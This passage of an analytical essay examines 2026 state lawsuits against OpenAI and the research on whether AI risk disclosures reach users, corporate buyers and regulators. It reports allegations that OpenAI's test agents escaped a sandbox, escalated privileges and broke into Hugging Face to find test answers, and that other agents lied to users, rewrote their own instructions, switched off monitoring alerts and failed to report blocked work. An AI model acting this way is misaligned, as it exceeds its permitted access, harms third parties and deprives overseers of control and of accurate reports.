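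Both sides can use OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Uthmeier treats this as proof that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI can reply that it published the warning, which is hard to reconcile with his allegation that it made no effort to inform the public. His best answer is that hardly any ChatGPT users read technical reports.

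### Altman's warnings as evidence against him

The Florida Attorney General, like the nonprofits suing five developers, quotes Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world. The Attorney General cites an article from June 2015, soon after Altman made the remark, which is a better source than the 2024 article the nonprofits cite. Altman is a defendant in the Florida case, so he can't object, as OpenAI might, that he made the remark before the company existed.

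Uthmeier uses these warnings to argue that ChatGPT is defectively designed. He alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew it could cause harm "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity" and released it anyway. This overstates what Altman said. He was writing in 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT existed, about machines more capable than people, and he did not say that a chatbot could wipe out humanity.

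A later remark by Altman, made in May 2023 when ChatGPT was already on sale, is more useful to Florida. He said he was nervous about an AI that could design new pathogens or "hack into computer systems", and three years later OpenAI's models did hack into computer systems.

That happened after Uthmeier filed his complaint, so he added it in September, when he asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. His motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into other companies' servers and government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). He argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz,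 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, an entry in a database of technology policy, lists both the lawsuit and the motion as under deliberation.

Florida's June complaint also seeks an order to stop OpenAI misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy group that supports applying existing consumer law to AI. A judge could grant this far more easily than a halt to development, since courts routinely order companies to change their adverts. But it would not make the models any less dangerous.

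### The eight states and "civilizational collapse"

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. They accuse OpenAI of making people think that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermines safety for profit, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida had made the accusation in almost the same words four months earlier.

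The eight states could include the summer's hacking in their claims from the start. They allege that OpenAI's models broke into other companies, lied to human users and wrote themselves new mission instructions, and that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the behaviour of "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident.

Idaho went furthest, alleging that OpenAI's recklessness and ChatGPT's dangerous features had caused the public to suffer deaths, cyberattacks and "now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." Civilizational collapse is an unusual allegation in a consumer protection case, but executives of several AI companies have described similar dangers, so Idaho can say that it is only repeating the industry's own view.

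The passage has two weaknesses as part of a deception claim. First, a state must connect the danger to something OpenAI misrepresented or misleadingly omitted, and OpenAI has published warnings about catastrophic risk for years. Second, Idaho attributes the threat partly to ChatGPT's features and content, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models during an internal test, and no consumer was using them.

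Unfairness is a better basis, because it depends on the injury rather than on what buyers believed. Someone who has never used ChatGPT could not reasonably avoid a disaster caused by OpenAI's research. But a court would still have to decide whether the threat of a disaster counts as a substantial injury. Idaho might do better to use the passage to support an order for stronger containment, since the actual break-ins are good evidence that one is needed.

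Some of the other allegations may be out of date. The Associated Press notes that they could all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, found in October that some of those protections did not work as intended.

These cases may also settle before any judge decides what "safe" means. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its social networks. OpenAI has said it wants to work with states on "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry", which leaves room for a similar deal. A settlement could protect teenagers better and sooner than a trial would, but it would probably leave the claims about safety testing and rogue agents unresolved.

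### The Hugging Face attack

California's case concerns OpenAI's research. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that the company claimed to monitor its models robustly and to test them in sandboxes (closed computer environments) strong enough to stop a model from breaking out.

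In July 2026, OpenAI was using one of these environments to test how well its models could hack. It had removed safeguards that its public products have. According to KQED, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves greater privileges, and moved through the company's internal research systems to a computer connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen login details and other methods.

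Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident."

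The delay is the most damaging fact for OpenAI's assurances, because it is hard to describe an experiment as under constant oversight if the company running it learns of an attack from the victim. The escape alone doesn't prove that OpenAI lied about its precautions, since even a well-built sandbox can have an unknown flaw.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, the company may have known that its assurances were false, but if they missed them, it may have believed that its monitoring worked when it did not. Bonta can win under California's Unfair Competition Law in either case, because he needs to show only that the statements were likely to deceive the public.

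The California Attorney General says the Hugging Face hack was one of many failures. He says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

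The dates of these failures will matter because a problem OpenAI discovered in October helps prove that it misled people in June only if the problem existed then. The figure of 80 could also include trivial episodes, which would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that nothing else came close to the July attack. Bonta says he can't tell, because OpenAI refused to give him details of every incident and answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

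OpenAI denies being uncooperative and says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's account that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may persuade a judge that OpenAI needs less supervision now, but they don't address the allegation that it misled people before the attack.

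The similar break-ins by Anthropic's models support OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out, but they are a weak defence against a deception claim, because a company can still misdescribe a problem that others share. Other states had been investigating OpenAI specifically since the summer. Iowa led 15 of them in demanding answers on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and Alabama opened its own investigation later that month.

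### Why California used older laws

The title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 to argue that OpenAI acted unlawfully under the Unfair Competition Law. But he doesn't need that argument, and OpenAI could answer that its statement about sandboxes was not about catastrophic risk, or that it made the statement in good faith.

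The Unfair Competition Law is also easier for Bonta to use than for the nonprofits suing OpenAI under it, because an attorney general does not have to show that he lost money or property. Boone reports that Bonta wants court orders, the return of money, and for the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

The financial penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta has named two OpenAI organisations and is asking for $2,500 per violation from each. If each loss of control counted once, 80 of them would cost:

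80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could instead count the misleading statements and the people they reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. OpenAI has far more customers, so a similar method could produce a very large penalty. But Bonta would have to show how many people encountered the company's assurances about its experiments, and most ChatGPT users have probably never read about OpenAI's sandboxes.

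A public nuisance claim avoids that difficulty because it does not depend on what anyone read. The attack harmed Hugging Face regardless of whether it was OpenAI's customer or believed the company's promises. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and he wants the court to order the company to remove the danger. OpenAI might have to pay for better monitoring or submit to outside checks, even if a judge found all its public statements accurate.

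Courts disagree about how far nuisance law should reach. California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against lead paint makers, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that nuisance law did not cover opioid marketing, partly because the court did not want to turn it into a general law on harmful products. Uthmeier's nuisance claim over ChatGPT is open to a similar objection. Bonta's is somewhat stronger because it concerns what OpenAI itself did to other people's computers, not how customers used a product. OpenAI could respond that the July attack has ended and that it has since improved its controls.

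### Testable claims: the example of *Shamoon v. General Motors*

A lawsuit about self-driving cars shows how a judge might compare OpenAI's assurances with the evidence. In *Shamoon v. General Motors*, shareholders sued over statements about Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology.

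The court treated the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy as testable against the regulator's record. It held that "fully driverless" was not actionable, so the shareholders could not base their case on that phrase. Under engineers' published definition, a Level 4 car can, within set conditions, drive itself without a person ready to take over. "Fully driverless" is looser and can mean only that nobody is sitting at the wheel, which was true of Cruise's cars even if staff elsewhere sometimes helped them.

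OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" resembles the phrase "fully driverless". Uthmeier can show that the company rushed a test or disbanded a team, but a judge has no standard for how much safety work would make safety "core". OpenAI could cite its system cards and safety staff as evidence that the statement is true. Uthmeier's best chance is to argue that the slogan strengthens more specific claims, such as the one about teenagers.

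The assurance that OpenAI tested dangerous models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight is closer to "Level 4". Engineers can establish whether a sandbox had a route to the internet, and records can show whether anyone was watching during the two and a half days. But the exact wording will matter, and Bonta paraphrases the assurances in the introduction to his complaint. The July attack would disprove a claim such as "we watch every test at all times", but it might not disprove "we monitor our models".

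Bonta also lacks the kind of record that the court had for Cruise. California licensed Cruise's cars and collected reports on them, but no agency licenses OpenAI's test environments. The closest thing Bonta has is what OpenAI has told his office, including its admission that it lost control more than 80 times. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI will probably have to hand over internal logs and messages, which could show when staff first noticed an escape and what they did about it.

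The comparison is limited because the GM shareholders sued under securities law. Plaintiffs usually have an easier time under consumer protection laws, since judges look at the overall impression a company creates. A state might therefore win a case over a phrase that would not support a shareholder's claim. The court in *Shamoon* also ruled only that the Level 4 claim was specific enough to litigate, not that it was false.

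### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC could bring its own deception case, which would apply nationwide. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent company, Meta and xAI, asking among other things how they test for harm and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

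The FTC used its power to study an industry, so the inquiry can lead to a public report or provide evidence for a separate case, but it cannot itself end in a fine or a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to hand over information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Its questions about chatbots concerned companionship and children, so even a thorough report might contain little about rogue agents or weapons.

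The FTC has acted faster when a company made a precise claim about safety. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons. One had missed a knife that was then used to stab a student. Evolv settled and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. Investigators could check Evolv's claim by carrying a knife through a scanner, but they would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to check whether a sandbox can contain OpenAI's newest model.

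## Whether users see, read and act on risk disclosures

OpenAI's 2023 warning about GPT-4 was in a technical report that few ChatGPT users will have opened. A warning protects customers only if they see it, read it, understand it and then do something differently. People drop out at every step, and the losses multiply. Suppose half of a chatbot's users see a notice, a tenth of those people read it, half of the readers understand it, and a tenth of those who understand it change what they do:

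50% × 10% × 50% × 10% = 0.25%

A risk notice changes behaviour only if users see it, read it and act on it, so fixing a single step achieves little. Suppose half of a company's users see a notice, but only one in 400 of all users reads it and acts on it. If the company made the notice impossible to miss, it would still change the behaviour of only one user in 200.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling customers about catastrophic risk changes what they believe, buy or use. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares people's opinions before and after a book talk at Harvard, notes that there is little research on how audiences revise their views of the danger. The best evidence about customers comes from studies of terms of service and of notices about errors, flattery and medical advice. Applying this evidence to warnings about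 extinction is an inference, because subscribers can check a doubtful answer but can't take a similar precaution against extinction.

### Seeing a warning

The notice most users have a chance to see is the line near the text box. In ChatGPT, this line has read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Warnings inside the answers have become much rarer, at least in medicine.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of such answers fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For questions about X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin, the share fell from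 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

The decline is real but somewhat less dramatic than these figures indicate. The baseline for the medical questions comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they used the API, which does not show the warning that appears under the chat box. Every model they tested is now old.

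Sharma and colleagues found that models which interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. An accurate model still makes some mistakes, and users may be less prepared for them if it is usually right. This weakens the argument companies could make that better models need fewer warnings.

Companies also influence what people see when they sign up. Obar, who studies online consent, argues in ProMarket that "clickwraps", buttons that let people agree without opening the terms, are partly to blame for nobody reading them. OpenAI and Anthropic could show a short warning before the button and put the full terms behind it. More people would then see the warning, though many would probably still click straight through.

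### Reading the terms

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. A quick-join button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. People spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% accepted them.

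Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had planted clauses that any reader of the terms should have noticed. One let NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and employers, and another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. They report that 98% of participants missed these clauses. The few who rejected the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted.

Older people behaved much the same way. *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 or over. This time 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and participants spent 81 seconds on the terms. More than four in five agreed to terms that asked for a kidney or another "redundant organ".

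These are the strongest findings on any of the four steps, because the researchers measured what people did instead of asking them. But the experiment used a free service that nobody depended on, and someone connecting an agent to their bank account might take more care. No comparable experiment has tested that.

Skipping the terms may also be sensible. A subscriber can't negotiate with OpenAI, so spending 16 minutes reading the terms would only tell them what they must accept anyway. In a 2016 submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, also titled *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar compares such documents to homework given to people who went online to see their friends. He concludes that shorter and clearer policies would not be enough because people also need a reason to care.

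### Ten hours of reading for one product

A diligent Claude customer in September 2026 would have started with the consumer terms and the system card for Fable 5.1, and a month later could have added the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus. Reading all three would take about 9 to 10 hours at 250 to 280 words a minute, the speed Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch used for an average adult. The risk factors are about 69,800 words long. The system card has more than 200 pages, or about 80,000 words if each page has 400. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's terms are about as long as NameDrop's, which were about 4,200 words, judging by their reading time.

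| Document | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer terms | 4,200 (assumed) | 15 to 17 minutes |
| System card | 80,000 (estimated) | 4.8 to 5.3 hours |
| Risk factors in the prospectus | 69,800 | 4.2 to 4.7 hours |
| Total | 154,000 | 9.2 to 10.3 hours |

Technical passages would slow most people down, so the actual reading time is probably longer. The customer would also have to read a new card with each release. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November, and reading three cards of this length would take about 15 hours.

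Other digital services also have long documents. *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar, 2024) found that the terms and privacy policies of 57 of 70 digital services took at least an hour to read. The longest, from the Canadian telephone company TELUS, had 123,049 words. The documents about Claude would be even longer, although Anthropic does not ask subscribers to read or accept the card or the prospectus.

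Anthropic's one-sentence warning to investors about existential risk has 61 words and takes about 14 seconds to read. Even the average NameDrop user, who spent 51 seconds on the terms, could have read it if it had come first. The evidence needed to judge the warning, such as what the model did in tests and how the company reached its rating, takes ten hours to read. A company could therefore warn every subscriber quite easily, but it would be harder to help them decide whether the warning was right.

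### Understanding a warning and acting on it

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false information from chatbots. It separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Researchers often treat these as one response, but a person can doubt an answer and still use it.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested how readers respond to ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read an article, which for most of them was a one-sided case for cutting taxes on the rich, written with ChatGPT. Some then saw the notice. It had no detectable effect on their trust in AI or on how far they adopted the article's reasoning. With about 100 people in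 each group, the researchers could have missed a small effect, and their evidence that trust stayed the same was weak.

Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI systems get things wrong. They trusted AI less, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims afterwards worked better. Telling people that a source is unreliable seems less effective than telling them which of its claims is wrong.

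A larger experiment had a similar result. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

- a statement that the chatbot was AI, not human
- a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
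- the same warning, plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The plain statement had no detectable effect. Both explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation, which would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of trust to between the 43rd and 46th. But people who saw these warnings remained about as sure that they had been right in the quarrel and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

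The explicit warnings also made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. A company that adds such a banner may therefore lose some business without protecting the customers who stay, which gives it little reason to add one voluntarily. Warnings about flattery may be especially hard to act on, though, because flattery affects how people see themselves. A warning about an agent that deletes files could be easier to act on.

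The evidence about medical advice is weaker. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and fever. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. In one conversation about a headache with disturbed vision, 36% judged the advice accurate, though the researchers had labelled it inaccurate. But the conversations also differed in several other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

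Some people may take a warning as a reason to trust the product. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people, most of them highly educated, and some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The sample is small, and the study's main measure is doubtful because participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw one. The idea is still plausible, and it matters for companies that market themselves as careful. A subscriber who read Anthropic's warning about extinction might conclude that the company is safe because it is honest.

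Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed results for general notices about errors. In one study they cite, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with the standard notice as without it. In another, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the system tended to fail.

OpenAI gave customers such a description when it reported that its new models sometimes failed to mention that a missing file had blocked their work. A bank could respond by checking the agent's file list, but it could do very little with the sentence "AI poses catastrophic risks". A notice about extinction would therefore probably change some users' opinion of the company but have almost no effect on how they use the product.

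### What the public believes

Many Americans believe AI could destroy humanity even though the terms they accepted don't mention it, but how many depends heavily on the question asked. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 survey for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. About eight months later, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

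Belief probably did not halve in those months. The pollsters used different questions and samples, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer for someone who has never thought about the matter.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, and 17% were almost certain it could, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Quinnipiac University asked about concern rather than likelihood in a poll published at the end of the month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

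Concern is common in both parties but higher among Democrats. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of disaster. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which asked about AI's risks in general. In that poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

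Most people who expect a catastrophe do not act as if they do. In the poll Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and about 93% of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their two most important issues. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

A voter can sincerely fear AI and still rank the cost of rent above it, especially if no candidate offers a clear choice on AI. People also see little sign of danger in their own experience with it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while many who build it worry that it could destroy humanity.

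Some people may be using AI less than before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, most of whom took part in both. Between late winter and early summer 2026, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Respondents were not asked why. Summer holidays could explain part of the decline, which came before the September warnings.

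In the summer survey, 54% of people who didn't use AI expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. This could be because using AI reassures people or because worried people avoid it. If using AI is reassuring, warnings may alarm customers less than they would the general public.

People are much more willing to support rules than to change their own habits. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought the technology was moving too quickly. Supporting regulation is a reasonable way to act on a warning about a danger that no customer can reduce alone, and counting cancelled subscriptions would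 not measure it.

### Whether people learned of the danger from sellers or from news

No poll appears to have asked people where they first heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. They can't have learned it from OpenAI's consumer terms, which don't mention extinction, and few probably found it in a system card. News reports and social media are the obvious alternatives. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* reports that when a big story breaks, 36% of Americans turn first to a news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. That survey was not about AI, so it is only indirect evidence.

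Much of what the journalists reported still came from the AI companies themselves. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman gave their warnings in interviews, essays and speeches, and Coxon and Evan Hubinger wrote about Anthropic from the inside. A subscriber may therefore have heard the warning in Amodei's own words without Anthropic sending it to them as a customer. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that talk of dangerous power helps companies raise money but frightens consumers.

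People seem to believe the warnings without much liking those who give them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% must therefore have held both views:

73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

Only 26% of people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. People can distrust executives and still believe them when they criticise their own product.

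Accounts of real incidents may persuade people who are unmoved by executives' warnings. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August by Engagious, a message-testing firm. Participants rated a script as they listened. The first script cited warnings by Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, and liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and many participants who had dismissed the danger now took it seriously.

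Most participants in the second round of focus groups had never heard of the break-in, although OpenAI had announced it on July 21 and the round took place in mid-August. Focus groups are small, and the firm gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Still, the result fits the experiments on disclaimers, in which describing a specific failure helped people more than a general caution did. The participants' unfamiliarity with the break-in also suggests that a company can disclose a serious event publicly and promptly without most of the public finding out.

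The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups, after a decade of persuading elite institutions, are now turning to people who make social media videos. One such group, the Seismic Foundation, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. This is compatible with the high figures in other polls, because people can think a disaster is possible but worry more about their jobs and children.

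### The case against mandated disclosure

California's SB 53 relies largely on making developers publish information. The best-known case against this kind of law is the 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, in which the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is among the most common and least successful forms of regulation.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information to require, companies provide it properly, and ordinary people read it and use it well. They think the public's part fails most reliably, because people dislike making complicated decisions and much prefer advice to data.

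They think shortening each document helps less than it seems to. Some choices are complicated, and a simple form has to leave out the details that make them complicated. People also get disclosures from their bank, doctor, landlord and telephone company, so even a good one competes with hundreds of others for their attention. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule costs the government little and looks like a response to the problem. They may then pass it instead of a rule that would have worked.

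This argument is hard to rebut for individual AI subscribers. The NameDrop experiments and the ten hours of reading about Claude both support it. A notice about mistakes is short, but it still barely changes what people do. Cutting a system card to one page would also remove most of what an expert needs to challenge a company's rating.

Supporters of disclosure often argue that it can help people who never read it, because journalists, watchdogs, insurers and purchasing staff can read it for them. For example, US law has required many factories since the late 1980s to publish how much of each toxic chemical they release. Few neighbours studied the tables, but reporters used them to name the largest polluters, and reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade. Changes in how companies counted their releases explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

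AI disclosures also have some close readers. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's safety framework with a system card and accused the company of breaking its promise. Zvi Mowshowitz challenged Anthropic's reasons for its ratings. Reporters read 93 pages of risk factors and put the sentence about extinction in their headlines, where it reached people who would not have read the prospectus.

In his submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar calls giving people notice and choice "a great place to start, but a terrible place to finish". He compares privacy policies with tax returns, which millions of people complete because they can get help. Tax advisers have paying clients and a deadline, but nobody has to pay the Midas Project to read the next system card. Reporters look for what will interest their readers, which may not be what a particular customer needs to know.

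People who read disclosures on others' behalf also need documents they can compare. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, warns that technical disclosures without a common format put a heavy burden on users. The lack of a common format also makes it hard to tell whether a company left something out deliberately or didn't know it. Even an expert can't compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings for automated AI research, because the two companies use different thresholds.

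### Corporate buyers

If risk disclosure works for any customers, it should work for businesses that buy AI, since they have money, specialists and a contract to negotiate. There seems to be no published survey of how many of them open a system card or safety framework, and opinion is divided on how they use these documents. An essay on Thomas Jankowski's website claims that the purchasing officer who signs the contract never sees the card, and that compliance staff only confirm that one exists. *The Model Card Your Procurement Team Treated Like a Datasheet* (tianpan.co, 2026) claims that buyers do use the card but mistake its description of how a model behaved in tests for a promise by the seller.

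Neither author offers data, and each could be right about different companies. Mistaking a test result for a guarantee, as described at tianpan.co, would be the more dangerous error, because a bank that did so might remove a check it needed. Some warranties cover what the documentation describes, so a buyer's lawyers would have to determine whether the card counts as documentation under that contract.

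Cost is a poor excuse for a large buyer. Take a bank that pays Anthropic $40,000 a month, or $480,000 a year, and suppose an analyst costs it $100 an hour. Ten hours of reading would come to:

10 × $100 = $1,000

That is about 0.2% of the annual bill. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about accumulation also applies to companies. If the bank had 500 suppliers with equally long documents, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one employee's time. The bank would have to choose which to read, and the documents for an agent that can move customers' money ought to be among the first.

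The bank also has good legal reasons to read risk disclosures. US regulators expect banks to investigate important suppliers before signing a contract and to monitor them afterwards. Businesses may also be held responsible for what their chatbots tell people. In a Canadian case described by Blanchard and colleagues, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website.

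These incentives apply to only part of the card. The bank would lose money if an attacker hijacked its agent, so its analyst has a reason to study the results on prompt injection. But if the same model helped a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims would have no connection with the bank, so the analyst could skip the 31 pages on catastrophic risk and still do the job. Corporate buyers are therefore much more likely to read evidence about everyday failures than evidence about mass death, which leaves mainly watchdogs, journalists and officials to read the pages on catastrophic risk.

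Insurers could fill some of the gap. An insurer that covers hundreds of businesses using Claude can read one card, spread the cost of reading it over all of them, and charge more for an agent with weak safeguards. It also has to worry about one flaw causing losses at every client on the same day, which no single client would consider. But an insurer can also protect itself by excluding AI from the policy, without reading anything. And if a catastrophe could exceed what the whole industry can pay, as Anthropic warned its investors, insurers have no reason to measure the losses beyond that point.

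Sharing the work would reduce banks' costs, though it wouldn't supply the missing incentive. Banks already use standard questionnaires to assess suppliers' security. They could add questions that an analyst can answer from a system card, such as how often attackers hijacked the model in tests and whether the published results apply to the version on sale. They could also ask whether the developer has raised any of its risk ratings since the contract began. Anthropic, which develops Claude, raised at least one of its ratings between June and September 2026.

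## Whether disclosures inform lawmakers and regulators

Officials have more reason than a customer such as a bank to read the pages of a system card on biological weapons, because officials can require tests or delay a release. They also receive information that customers never see. Developers must send some reports to California and the EU, and they brief federal agencies in private. Most of this information is confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell what an official knew before making a decision.

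### What California and the EU have received

California's Office of Emergency Services uses an online portal to collect the confidential reports that SB 53 requires, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office does not appear to have published how many reports it received in the law's first eleven months.

The first anonymised summary of incidents reported under SB 53 is due in 2027, and it may be less informative than lawmakers expect. The law mostly counts incidents in which someone was hurt, so the summary could accurately list none for 2026, even though models escaped from tests dozens of times that year. A legislator who saw only the total might conclude that little had gone wrong.

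Anonymity is also hard to keep when so few companies file reports. If the office received three reports in a year and one described a model built into a social network, most readers could guess the developer. The office might then have to remove the detail that showed which safeguard had failed. The yearly summary also covers only incidents. It does not have to include the quarterly risk assessments that developers send for models they use internally.

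Lawmakers may see more than the summary, because SB 53 lets the office send individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets and public safety. The office has not announced sharing any.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the problem SB 53 is meant to ease. If officials act before they understand the technology, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for certainty, they may be too late. The law relies on companies to manage their own risks and report on them, and these disclosures should give officials better evidence for the next law. The report warns that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Some expertise also moves through hiring. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency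 Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

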